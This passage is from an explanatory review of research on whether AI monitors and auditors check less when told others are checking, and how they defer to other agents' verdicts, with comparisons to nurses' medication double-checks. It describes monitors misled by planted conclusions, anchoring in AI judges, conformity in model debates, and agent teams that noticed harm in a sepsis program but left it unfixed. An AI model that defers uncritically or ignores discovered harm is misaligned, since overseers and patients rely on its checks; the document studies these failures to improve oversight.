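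These studies suggest that diffusion of responsibility plausibly contributes but is a poor general explanation. The best direct evidence is the drop in performance among early-career first checkers, and even there it accounts for only part of the shortfall. On real wards, where almost every check is primed, researchers have not separated the effects of reduced effort from those of deference.

### Whether hospitals should keep the rule

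Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion. In Sydney, a second check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. ECRI favours keeping independent checks but using them selectively.

The 2026 trial gives some support to both positions. It found a benefit from independent checks, but the nurses overwhelmingly said that such checks were not feasible on a busy ward. If the nurses are right, a hospital that mandates independent checks will mostly get primed ones, and the Sydney study found no benefit from compulsory primed checks. A hospital with enough staff to keep a few checks independent for its most dangerous drugs could expect more benefit, especially if experienced nurses do them.

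A project listed in ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies, will test whether wards can reduce routine double-checking and support safe single checking instead. Researchers will shadow nurses for five to seven sessions of four to six hours. The project aims to find out whether the change is practical and acceptable to staff, and to prepare for a randomised trial that could measure its effects.

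## Whether language models check less when told others are checking

A language model doesn't get tired and effort is no burden to it, so if AI monitors check less when they know about other monitors, there must be another reason. There isn't much evidence from AI models. Nearly all of it dates from 2026, and most of the experiments tested agents doing a job, not monitors inspecting another system's work.

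### Why a model might check less

Language models might check less when told others are checking because they imitate people. They learn by predicting human text, which includes many examples of people leaving things to their colleagues and many textbook accounts of the bystander effect. A model told that it is one of five reviewers might therefore act as a human in that position would. If so, models should check less as the group grows, and less when the prompt mentions "four colleagues" than when it mentions "four automated scans" that are just as reliable.

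Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, found little sign of a bystander effect by default. They restaged Darley and Latané's seizure experiment with 26 role-playing agents built on Meta's open Llama-3-70B model. Plain agents took responsibility nearly 100% of the time in groups of two, three and six. The rate fell with group size, as it does in humans, only after the researchers added a module that made agents imagine past or future scenes (100%, 62% and 38%, respectively). Because they designed the module to make agents more human, the result shows that a model can act out the bystander effect, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary monitor would.

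A second possibility is that the model treats "others will check" as information about how careful to be. An earlier monitor may have left few problems to find, and a later monitor that catches most misses makes each miss less harmful. These are sensible reasons to check less, and they don't require any social instinct. If so, the model should check less when the prompt describes the other monitors as reliable, and it shouldn't matter whether they are people, models or simple scans.

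The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* behaved much like this, although nobody told it about other monitors. Its prompt gave an error rate and the costs of checking, and it could look up the facts behind each line of a draft. When the prompt put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft (nine would cover every line). Adding a warning to treat claims about the track record as unverified only reduced that drop to 7.0. The reviewer fixed every wrong figure its lookups exposed, so the extra misses came from making fewer lookups.

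By the same arithmetic, telling a monitor about another monitor could remove its reason to check. At an error rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30, so each missed error lost 600 minutes and checking saved time above an error rate of 4.5%. Suppose the prompt adds that another monitor will catch 80% of whatever this one misses. A missed error now loses 120 minutes on average, and checking saves time only above an error rate of 22.5%. At an error rate of 10%, a reviewer that would have checked every line when working alone should now check none. If two parallel monitors are each told this about the other, both skip the check and the ensemble catches nothing.

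The change may also be abrupt. In 96% of its reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. A monitor like this could check as much as usual after most mentions of other monitors, then stop checking altogether after a particular one.

The third possible reason is training. A developer might reward short answers. It might also train several monitors together and reward them for what the group catches, which can produce lazy agents that leave the work to their partners. If training is the cause, monitors should check less in tasks that resemble their training, even if the prompt doesn't mention other monitors, and the effect should differ between developers. The experiments below didn't vary the training, so they can't test this directly.

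### Individual and shared duties in a supply chain

The simplest test is to tell some monitors that they are the only check and others that they are one of several. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026), a security vendor's study of an AI software pipeline, reports that all three AI verifiers blocked somewhat less often when their prompts described them as one of several. The verifier that blocked most did so 30% of the time in that condition and 41% when told it was the only check, but none of the three differences was significant.

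Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, ran a much larger experiment on how prompts describe responsibility. Six AI agents in a simulated supply chain handled raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution intake and retail intake. Each agent completed its step and filed a report in which it could flag an anomaly. In half of the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each of these runs was paired with an otherwise identical run without the defect.

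J can be calculated for the whole chain using the twins, and the chain counts as flagging a run if at least one agent does. No agent saw another's report, so deference could not affect the flags.

Arslan varied three things:

1. One, three or six companies ran the chain, which always had six agents.
2. A paragraph in the prompt described a duty either as the agent's own, which it could not delegate, or as one that all the agents shared.
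3. The duty was either responsibility for flagging anomalies or, as a control, a matter of documentation.

The practical instruction to report problems was the same in every run. Arslan tested 480 cases, each with and without the defect, in all 12 combinations, and ran every version five times. With six agents per run, this took 345,600 requests each for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Telling an agent that something is its personal duty adds emphasis, and emphasis alone might make a model more alert. To rule this out, the documentation control kept the individual or collective wording but removed the responsibility for anomalies. If emphasis were the whole explanation, individual wording should help equally with or without that responsibility.

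Before collecting the data, Arslan predicted that collective responsibility would do more damage as the number of companies grew, beyond any such change in the documentation version. This prediction failed. The estimated extra widening of the gap was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini (95% confidence interval −3.1 to 5.2) and −1.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (−4.1 to 1.5). The planned statistical model did not converge properly, but the three alternatives Arslan tried also gave intervals that included zero. The results rule out a large extra widening, though one of a few points remains possible for GPT-4.1 mini.

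Arslan then found that J was higher with individual wording than with collective wording, a gap that did not depend on the number of companies. The table shows the size of the gap.

| Duty described in the prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for anomalies, average | +3.8 points | +5.9 points |
| Most emphatic wording | +9.3 | +9.6 |
| Second wording | +0.8 | +5.2 |
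| Third wording | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Documentation, average | −4.6 | −4.7 |

This comparison was exploratory, because Arslan had not registered it in advance. Arslan has prepared a study to confirm it but has not yet run it.

For GPT-4.1 mini, the average gap comes almost entirely from the most emphatic wording, which told each agent that its responsibility was "yours alone and does not depend on what anyone else does". The other two wordings raised detection by 5.2 and 4.1 points but increased false alarms by almost as much, so the agents flagged more runs without telling defective ones from clean ones much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved with all three wordings, but the most emphatic one again had the largest effect.

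The documentation result is harder to explain, because individual wording lowered J there in both models and with all three wordings. Emphasis alone therefore can't account for the benefit of individual responsibility, since it should have moved J in the same direction in both versions. But a control should ideally show no effect, and this one changed J about as much as the responsibility version did. An agent with a personal duty towards documents may concentrate on its own paperwork and pay less attention to anomalies elsewhere, though this is only a guess. The drop in the control also makes the responsibility effect look larger, since it accounts for about half of the 8 to 11 point difference between the two versions.

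Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that agents check less when they know about others. Both prompts described agents working in the same chain, and neither told an agent that it was alone. The gap was just as large with one company as with six, but Arslan never changed the number of agents, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer adds a monitor.

The experiment also didn't measure effort. Each agent answered in a single reply of at most 512 tokens, and Arslan counted flags, not how much of the record the agent used. Arslan acknowledges that the design can't separate motivation from sophisticated instruction-following. An agent whose prompt describes flagging as a shared duty may reasonably infer that its own flag matters less, which would fit the information account.

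Some models miss problems regardless of how anyone describes their duties. Arslan screened seven other inexpensive models, and three of them flagged nothing in 300 calls each on defective runs. (A separate experiment in the same paper, on auditors that read the agents' reports, is about deference.)

### An announced auditor

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that other AI models would audit their work. Most of the losses they found came from something other than the reduced effort that their title suggests.

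Each model had to find an identification code in a set of log entries. The prompt began with a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. To find the right one, the model had to connect three facts scattered among irrelevant entries, for example by tracing a login session to a token and the token to a signature. Shehata and Li took 100 background texts from each of three benchmarks (GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge), but the models did not have to solve the benchmarks' problems.

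In one condition, the prompt mentioned no auditors. In another, it mentioned a single auditor that would evaluate the output and correct any errors. With two, three or five auditors, the prompt added that they had all already agreed on the wrong code. No auditor actually took part. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Background text | No auditor | One auditor, no verdict | Two auditors, agreed on wrong code | Five auditors, agreed on wrong code |
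|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-Challenge | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
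| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multi-Challenge | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Announcing one auditor changed accuracy by at most 0.04 in eight of the nine model-background pairs. Accuracy fell in five of those eight pairs and rose in none, so there may be a very small effect.

The large exception is GPT-5.4, whose accuracy on Multi-Challenge fell from 0.98 to 0.25. Its accuracy varied with the auditor named in the prompt (0.37 with GPT-5.4 itself, 0.27 with Gemini and 0.10 with Claude). The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of these trials and usually gave neither the right code nor the wrong one. Shehata and Li call this disengagement, and of all their results it looks the most like loafing.

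Another possible explanation is that models respond to the user conversations in Multi-Challenge instead of the puzzle, and that mentioning an auditor made this distraction worse for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only about half of these cases even without an auditor, and in most of the rest it apparently ignored the wrong code as well. The summary scores can't settle this, but reading the answers would help.

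The small changes in the other eight pairs don't prove that models are indifferent to a backup. The announced auditor would catch errors, which might encourage a model to relax, but it would also evaluate that model's own work. In the Berlin experiments, individual feedback restored people's effort. If models respond similarly, the two effects could cancel out.

### Why "bystander effect" is the wrong label

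The large losses came when the prompt said that at least two auditors had agreed on a wrong answer. In Darley and Latané's experiment, nobody told the students that the others had judged the seizure harmless. Shehata and Li's condition is closer to the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers after everyone else in the room had done so.

Shehata and Li regard the presence of others and pressure to conform as inseparable in a language model, and combine them in a single measure of "social load". But their one-auditor condition separates the two, and they conclude from it that "Social presence alone is therefore not the mechanism; anticipated consensus is". The finding is useful, but it contradicts the paper's title.

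The order of the auditors' names also mattered. With GAIA as the background, GPT-5.4 answered correctly 61% of the time when the prompt listed GPT-5.4 first and Claude second, but 37% of the time when it listed Claude first. Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain this difference, because the number of auditors stayed the same. It makes more sense if the model gives extra weight to the first opinion or to a source it treats as authoritative.

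The models' written reasoning also suggests deference. With SWE-bench as the background, GPT-5.4 scored 4.94 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts when it had no auditors and 3.40 when two auditors agreed on the wrong code, while its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.23. So it showed somewhat less work with the auditors, but it often found much of the evidence and still gave the wrong answer. With GAIA, GPT-5.4 scored about 1 out of 5 even when all its answers were correct, so those traces can't be used to judge effort.

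The paper also proposes a formula for the chance S that a model sticks to its own answer:

S = S₀ × e^(−(H/γ) × L)

Here S₀ is the chance without auditors, H is the difficulty of the task, γ is the model's resilience, and L is the social load. Each auditor adds to L according to its position in the list, its authority and whether it belongs to the same model family. Shehata and Li use the accuracy results to rank these influences, assuming that lower accuracy means a higher load. But they do not estimate numerical values for them, so the formula can't yet predict how much another auditor would lower the chance.

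In most of the affected pairs, accuracy was higher with five auditors than with two, although it should be lower if every auditor adds to the load. However, the larger groups also had different members. Groups made up of copies of one model allow a fairer comparison. On GAIA and Multi-Challenge, going from three copies to five lowered accuracy in eight of twelve such comparisons for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, by at most 11 points. This is weak evidence that the number of auditors matters once a false consensus exists.

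A complete design would need two conditions that the experiment left out. One is a single auditor that endorses the wrong code, which would show whether one opinion is enough. The other, which most resembles parallel monitoring, is two or more auditors that have given no verdict.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong code in only one of its 7,500 trials. It had a perfect score on two of the backgrounds, and its accuracy also barely changed on Multi-Challenge, where it could have fallen. Not all language models, then, share whatever makes GPT-5.4 follow a declared consensus. Differences in training could explain this, but so could many other differences between the three systems.

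### Teams that leave safety to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, gives the strongest evidence of something like diffusion of responsibility in AI agents. It compared single agents with teams of agents running the same Claude model. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, and each coder wrote one part of a program.

In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Programs from teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those from single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for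 Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be less prone to the problem, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

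Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams tested the whole program on real data less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did discover it. Averaged across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The researchers then adjusted for these three behaviours one at a time:

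| Adjusted for | Remaining advantage of a single agent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 points |
| Whether anyone tested the whole program | 18 points |
| Also, whether anyone discovered harm | 17 points |
| Also, whether anyone attempted a fix | 4 points |

Most of the drop comes at the last step, which suggests that failing to act on a problem mattered more than failing to look for one, as when an inspector notices something odd but leaves a colleague to report it. The breakdown is only suggestive, because the behaviours weren't randomly assigned and the order of the steps affects how much each seems to explain. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

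The researchers also varied which agents were responsible for safety. In one version, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, no matter who wrote the code, but this did not reliably help. In another, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 26 points, enough to match a single agent, though the change helped Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 less consistently. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

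Every coder in the first version had much the same duty and permission as the safety lead in the second, so this comparison comes closer to isolating diffusion of responsibility than the one between teams and single agents. The result also fits the volunteer's dilemma, where naming one person settles who should act. But timing could have contributed to the difference, because a coder who finishes early may have no complete program to test, while a safety lead has a reason to wait for one.

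The results still don't show that knowing about other monitors makes a monitor careless. The coders were building a program rather than inspecting someone else's work, and each had a narrower task than the single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be a sensible way to follow instructions. A monitor that receives only one part of a transcript might ignore a problem elsewhere for the same reason, but that explanation wouldn't apply to two monitors that both have the whole transcript.

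Adding reviewers did not reliably bring the teams up to the level of a single agent either. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone, with both general and safety-focused instructions.

### Separating the explanations

A group of models can underperform even when no member reduces its effort. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how much each extra agent adds to a debate between language models. By their formula, eight debating agents achieve at most about 1.3 times as much as one, while Ringelmann's eight rope-pullers exerted 3.9 times the force of one person. The agents' answers were highly correlated (0.56 to 0.85, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in human groups), so an extra agent often repeated what another had contributed. Bertalanič and Fortuna call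 the resemblance to Ringelmann's result a structural analogy and don't claim that the models loaf.

An experiment on loafing should measure models' checking directly rather than rely on asking them how responsible they feel. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made decisions alongside a partner, and what they said about responsibility was largely unrelated to how far they compromised.

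A better test would change only one sentence in the monitor's prompt. The sentence could state that the monitor is the only check, or that another AI monitor, a human colleague, or an automated scan is also reading the same transcript. No version should reveal a verdict, and some should state how reliable the other check is.

If the monitor imitates people, it should check less when told that a human colleague is also checking than when told about an equally reliable scan. Only the stated reliability should matter if the monitor treats the sentence as information. Testing the training explanation would require training two versions of one model, one with individual rewards and the other with shared rewards. Such an experiment would need about 300 problem transcripts per condition to reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 41% to 30%. It would also need harmless transcripts to show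 whether the monitor had only raised its threshold for flagging.

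## AI checkers that repeat the verdict they are given

It is unclear whether language models check less when they only know that others are checking, but there is good evidence that they follow verdicts they can see. The largest losses in Shehata and Li's experiment came when the prompt included other auditors' conclusions. Ordinary pipelines create a similar situation whenever one AI system reads another's report. If the second system agrees with the report without checking the work itself, both verdicts depend on the first system's examination.

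All the findings in this section come from AI models, though few of them were monitoring another system for misbehaviour. Most of the experiments recorded only the models' answers, so they can show that a checker repeated a verdict but not how much of the evidence it used before doing so.

### An auditor that reads other agents' reports

In Arslan's simulated supply chain, an agent that flagged an anomaly also included in its report a conclusion about where the fault began. Arslan asked an auditor, the open model Qwen3-30B, to name the step where the fault began. The auditor worked from the agents' reports, the same reports without those conclusions, or the raw documentation. The table shows how often it was right in each case.

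| Model running the agents | Had any agent named the true origin? | Full reports | Reports without the conclusion | Raw documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

In 59.5% of the GPT-4.1 mini cases, no agent had named the true origin. The auditor found it from the full reports in only 4.1% of these cases, although picking at random from the five steps where Arslan planted defects would have succeeded 20% of the time. The same auditor solved 60.3% of these cases from the raw documentation, so they were not especially hard, and the agents' conclusions had misled it. Those conclusions were often uninformative, because when a record was missing, GPT-4.1 mini blamed the first step in 95% of cases, wherever the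 gap was.

Reports differ from raw documents in many ways, so Arslan tested the effect of the conclusion by deleting only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from each report. Accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%, still below the 60.3% reached with raw documents, so the clause explains most of the loss but not all of it.

The deletion also helps distinguish deference from correlated errors. With the clause in place, 94.4% of the auditor's answers in these cases matched a step that some agent had named, compared with 3.4% without it. If the auditor and the agents had just tended to make the same mistakes, the auditor would still have given many of those wrong answers without the clause.

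Arslan had not registered this comparison in advance, but running both versions again in shuffled order gave almost the same gain. The auditor also left fewer cases unanswered without the clause, so it did not improve by skipping hard cases. For Claude Haiku 4.5, part of the gain came from cases where an agent's free text named the true step or the company responsible. Excluding those cases reduced the gain from 26.7 points to 20.1.

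However, removing the clause lowered the auditor's accuracy when the conclusion was right. The drop was 14.7 points when at least one GPT-4.1 mini agent had named the true origin, and 9.0 points when at least one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent had. When a Claude agent had found the origin, the auditor did better with the full reports than with the raw documents, so the agents' conclusions could contain useful information.

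### False alarms and silence

Arslan also gave the auditor reports from runs without any defect, and told it that there might or might not be one. In 7,996 of these runs every agent had stayed silent, and the auditor made no allegation in any of them. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor "originates almost nothing", but a perfect auditor would also have made no allegations, since there were no defects to find. A better test would use defective runs in which every agent was silent, but Arslan does not report results for those runs separately.

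When an agent had wrongly flagged a clean run, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. English radiologists similarly followed a first reader's decision to recall a woman, but not a decision to clear her.

Instructions can also supply a verdict. An earlier version of the auditor's prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect. With that wording, the auditor reported one in 62.3% of the silent, clean runs from GPT-4.1 mini and 83.3% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who tells a monitor that a transcript "contains suspicious behaviour" may therefore get a flag that reflects the prompt more than the transcript.

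### Stronger auditors and a second setting

Arslan repeated the deletion with two more capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on about 200 cases for each combination. Another replication used a software delivery chain in which different vendors' agents built, tested and scanned a program. The table covers only cases where no agent had named the true origin.

| Test | Model running the agents | Full reports | Reports without the conclusion |
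|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Software delivery | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.8% | 54.5% |
| Software delivery | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

Hiding the wrong conclusion helped every time. Stronger models were not necessarily more independent. GPT-5 did about as badly as Qwen3-30B when given GPT-4.1 mini's full reports, and it improved less when the conclusion was hidden. Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to mislead, at least with reports from Claude Haiku 4.5.

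The loss from hiding correct conclusions varied much more. With GPT-4.1 mini's reports, the two stronger auditors lost 30 and 17.5 points. There was no clear loss with Claude Haiku 4.5's reports or in the software setting. Arslan suggests that the software records contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the origin without help. If so, that evidence did not protect the auditor from a wrong conclusion, because it still scored only 6.8% and 11.5% when the clause was there.

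### How unreliable a verdict must be before hiding it pays

Whether to hide earlier conclusions depends on how often they are wrong. Arslan expresses the trade-off as

change in accuracy = P(wrong) × (gain when wrong) + P(correct) × (loss when correct)

where the loss is a negative number. "Wrong" here means that no agent named the true origin. For GPT-4.1 mini, the gain was 41.2 points and the loss 14.7. If the conclusions are wrong 10% of the time, hiding them lowers accuracy by about 9 points (0.1 × 41.2 − 0.9 × 14.7). If they are wrong half the time, it raises accuracy by about 13. The two effects cancel when

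P(wrong) = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) ≈ 26%

The same calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a break-even point of 25%. Its agents all missed the origin in about 27% of cases, which is close to that point, and deleting the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy (from 63.2% to 63.5%).

The formula fits the GPT-4.1 mini results less well. With 59.5% of conclusions wrong, it predicts a rise of 18.6 points, but the overall accuracy that Arslan reports rose by only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. Arslan does not reconcile the two figures. The break-even of 26% is also imprecise, because the extremes of Arslan's confidence intervals would put it anywhere from about 10% to 42%. For the stronger auditors reading GPT-4.1 mini's reports, the break-even is between about 30% and 57%. A developer would have to measure both effects on their own system, using cases where the right answer is known.

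Real problems are rare in monitoring, so an earlier monitor's "no problem" might be right 99% of the time. Under the formula, the next monitor should then see that verdict. But the next monitor is there to catch the other 1%, and overall accuracy gives each of those cases no more weight than a routine clearance. If correcting a wrong verdict is worth 100 times as much as preserving a right one, the break-even error rate from Arslan's figures for GPT-4.1 mini falls from 26% to about 0.4%. Hiding the verdict is then better even if the earlier monitor is right 99% of the time.

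### Earlier scores and labels

Deference also affects models that grade other models' work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen low score, presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. Average scores fell clearly for seven of the eight models, by up to 0.7 points. The effect was smallest for code review, though only five of the texts were in that category.

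Another test used real messages from a compliance system, which people had labelled compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them, and GPT-4.1 checked these with and without seeing the wrong label.

| GPT-4.1's answer | Without the earlier label | With the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Same wrong label as the classifier | 65.8% | 81.5% |

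Seeing the label roughly halved the number of corrections. But even without seeing it, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the classifier in about two thirds of cases. Hiding the label would therefore have removed the 16 points due to deference but left the shared errors, which were much more common. Arslan found the reverse with GPT-4.1 mini, where the agents' mistakes almost disappeared once the auditor couldn't see them.

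Kapetanovic and colleagues also attached wrong labels to messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong label for 17 of them (10.2%). It deferred far less than Arslan's auditor, perhaps because GPT-4.1 could read each message itself, while Arslan's auditor relied mostly on what the agents had written.

Warning the model to ignore earlier verdicts eliminated the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages. But in a test of GPT-4.1 on one of the scored texts, the score still fell by about as much as it did without the warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that fall larger.

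### Conformity when models debate

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. An agent can change its answer for reasons other than deferring to the others. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five GPT-4o agents and exam questions on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers, the agents changed 37% of their answers.

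Hao and colleagues then looked at the 3,277 answers that agents had kept after this reconsideration. After seeing the others' answers, agents switched to another agent's answer in 960 of these cases (29%). Slightly more of those switches corrected a mistake (349) than replaced a right answer with a wrong one (295), and the other 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another.

Even so, reading one another's full reasoning did not make the group's decisions more accurate. A majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, the same as after the agents had reconsidered alone, although reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens. Persuasive reasoning could also do harm. In a sample of cases chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% of the time when the answer came with a plausible but false explanation.

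Hao and colleagues gave a prompt to think independently to the agents most likely to switch. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Arslan's experiment showed the same trade-off, in which a general instruction to resist others leads models to reject good advice as well as bad. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found one exception. On exam subjects that the models could reliably work out for themselves, reasoning before answering made them better at both rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), step-by-step reasoning halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Reasoning may help less when a model has to give a score, as in the test with GPT-4.1, because there is no single answer to derive.

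A longer chain can amplify an early opinion. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents built on 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs one after another, based on the titles and lyrics. When the agents saw a list ranked by earlier recommendations, the choices of the first 30 predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that chose alone did. This was true of all 13 models, though more capable ones generally herded less. Song recommendations have no correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy. But a developer who shows each monitor a running count of earlier flags would create the same kind of feedback.

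### When the reviewer's verdict goes back to the author

In a review-and-revise pipeline, a reviewer accepts or rejects an agent's work, and the agent revises what was rejected. Here deference can cause harm in the other direction, if the agent accepts a mistaken criticism. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested three reviewers on the same 100 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the solutions, and 52 of them were correct.

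| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | J | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the solver | 41 | 18 | 0.51 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 0.54 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 52% |

When the solver's own model was the reviewer, it rejected the most answers and caught the most errors. But it also rejected a third of the correct answers, and its 6-point accuracy gain was not statistically significant. The more selective gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 points without turning any correct answers into wrong ones. The difference between the two reviewers' final results could still be due to chance (p = 0.24).

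The two reviewers have almost equal values of J, but this understates gpt-oss-20b's advantage because it used a much higher threshold. Under the bell-curve model, gpt-oss-20b would have caught about 97% of the errors instead of 85% if it had lowered its threshold until it rejected as many correct answers as the other reviewer. That estimate is rough because it depends on a single false rejection.

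The solver limited the damage by keeping its answer in 15 of the 18 cases where its own model had wrongly rejected it. It accepted the rejection in the other three, and all three answers became wrong. A poor reviewer can therefore look harmless in a pipeline if nobody records which rejections the solver acted on.

Ignoring the reviewer hurts accuracy when the criticism is right. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer to an open discussion among three agents, using 4,181 olympiad problems. The dedicated reviewer's warnings were correct more often (86% against 64%), but useful criticism changed the next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% in the discussion. The discussion also solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%), though it used about 50% more tokens. Forcing the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy.

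A solver can be right to doubt an answer and still replace it with a wrong one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that when models changed an answer during debate or self-correction, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Monitors have an easier job in this respect because they can flag a suspicious action without knowing what the agent should have done instead.

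### Letting the checker gather its own evidence

Seeing the author's claims seems to do less harm when a checker can test the work itself. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a separate critic that started with a fresh context and could run its own checks on the finished program. One version of the critic based its checks only on the task's requirements, while another also used the agent's assumptions and claims. The researchers tried each version with only the agent's changes and with the full record of its work. The table shows how many percentage points each design added to the agents' success rate, averaged over seven models.

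| What the critic saw | What guided its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only | Requirements | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes only | Requirements and agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Full record | Requirements | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Full record | Requirements and agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Every design helped. Ignoring the agent's claims was slightly better in three of the four comparisons and worse in the fourth, with differences of only one to two points on about 30 tasks per benchmark. These results measure whether the agent eventually succeeded, not whether the critic repeated a false claim, so they don't contradict Arslan's. But they suggest hiding claims matters less when the critic can run the program and see whether it works.

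Some developers keep the checker from seeing the reasoning behind the work it reviews. In *AutoResearch* (2026), an automated research system, the critic receives the plan, the experimental results and the evaluation criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that produced them. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the review agent's instructions forbid it to read the authors' reasoning and also require it to remeasure every reported figure, because reported and measured values had disagreed more than once.

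Rerunning everything is expensive, and many monitors can't repeat what an agent did. For those cases, Arslan proposes keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a developer can withhold the conclusion from the auditor and still pass it to others who need it. As with human inspectors, the developer could reveal the conclusion after the auditor files its own verdict, and a person could then look at any case where the two differ.

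## Monitors that miss the same things

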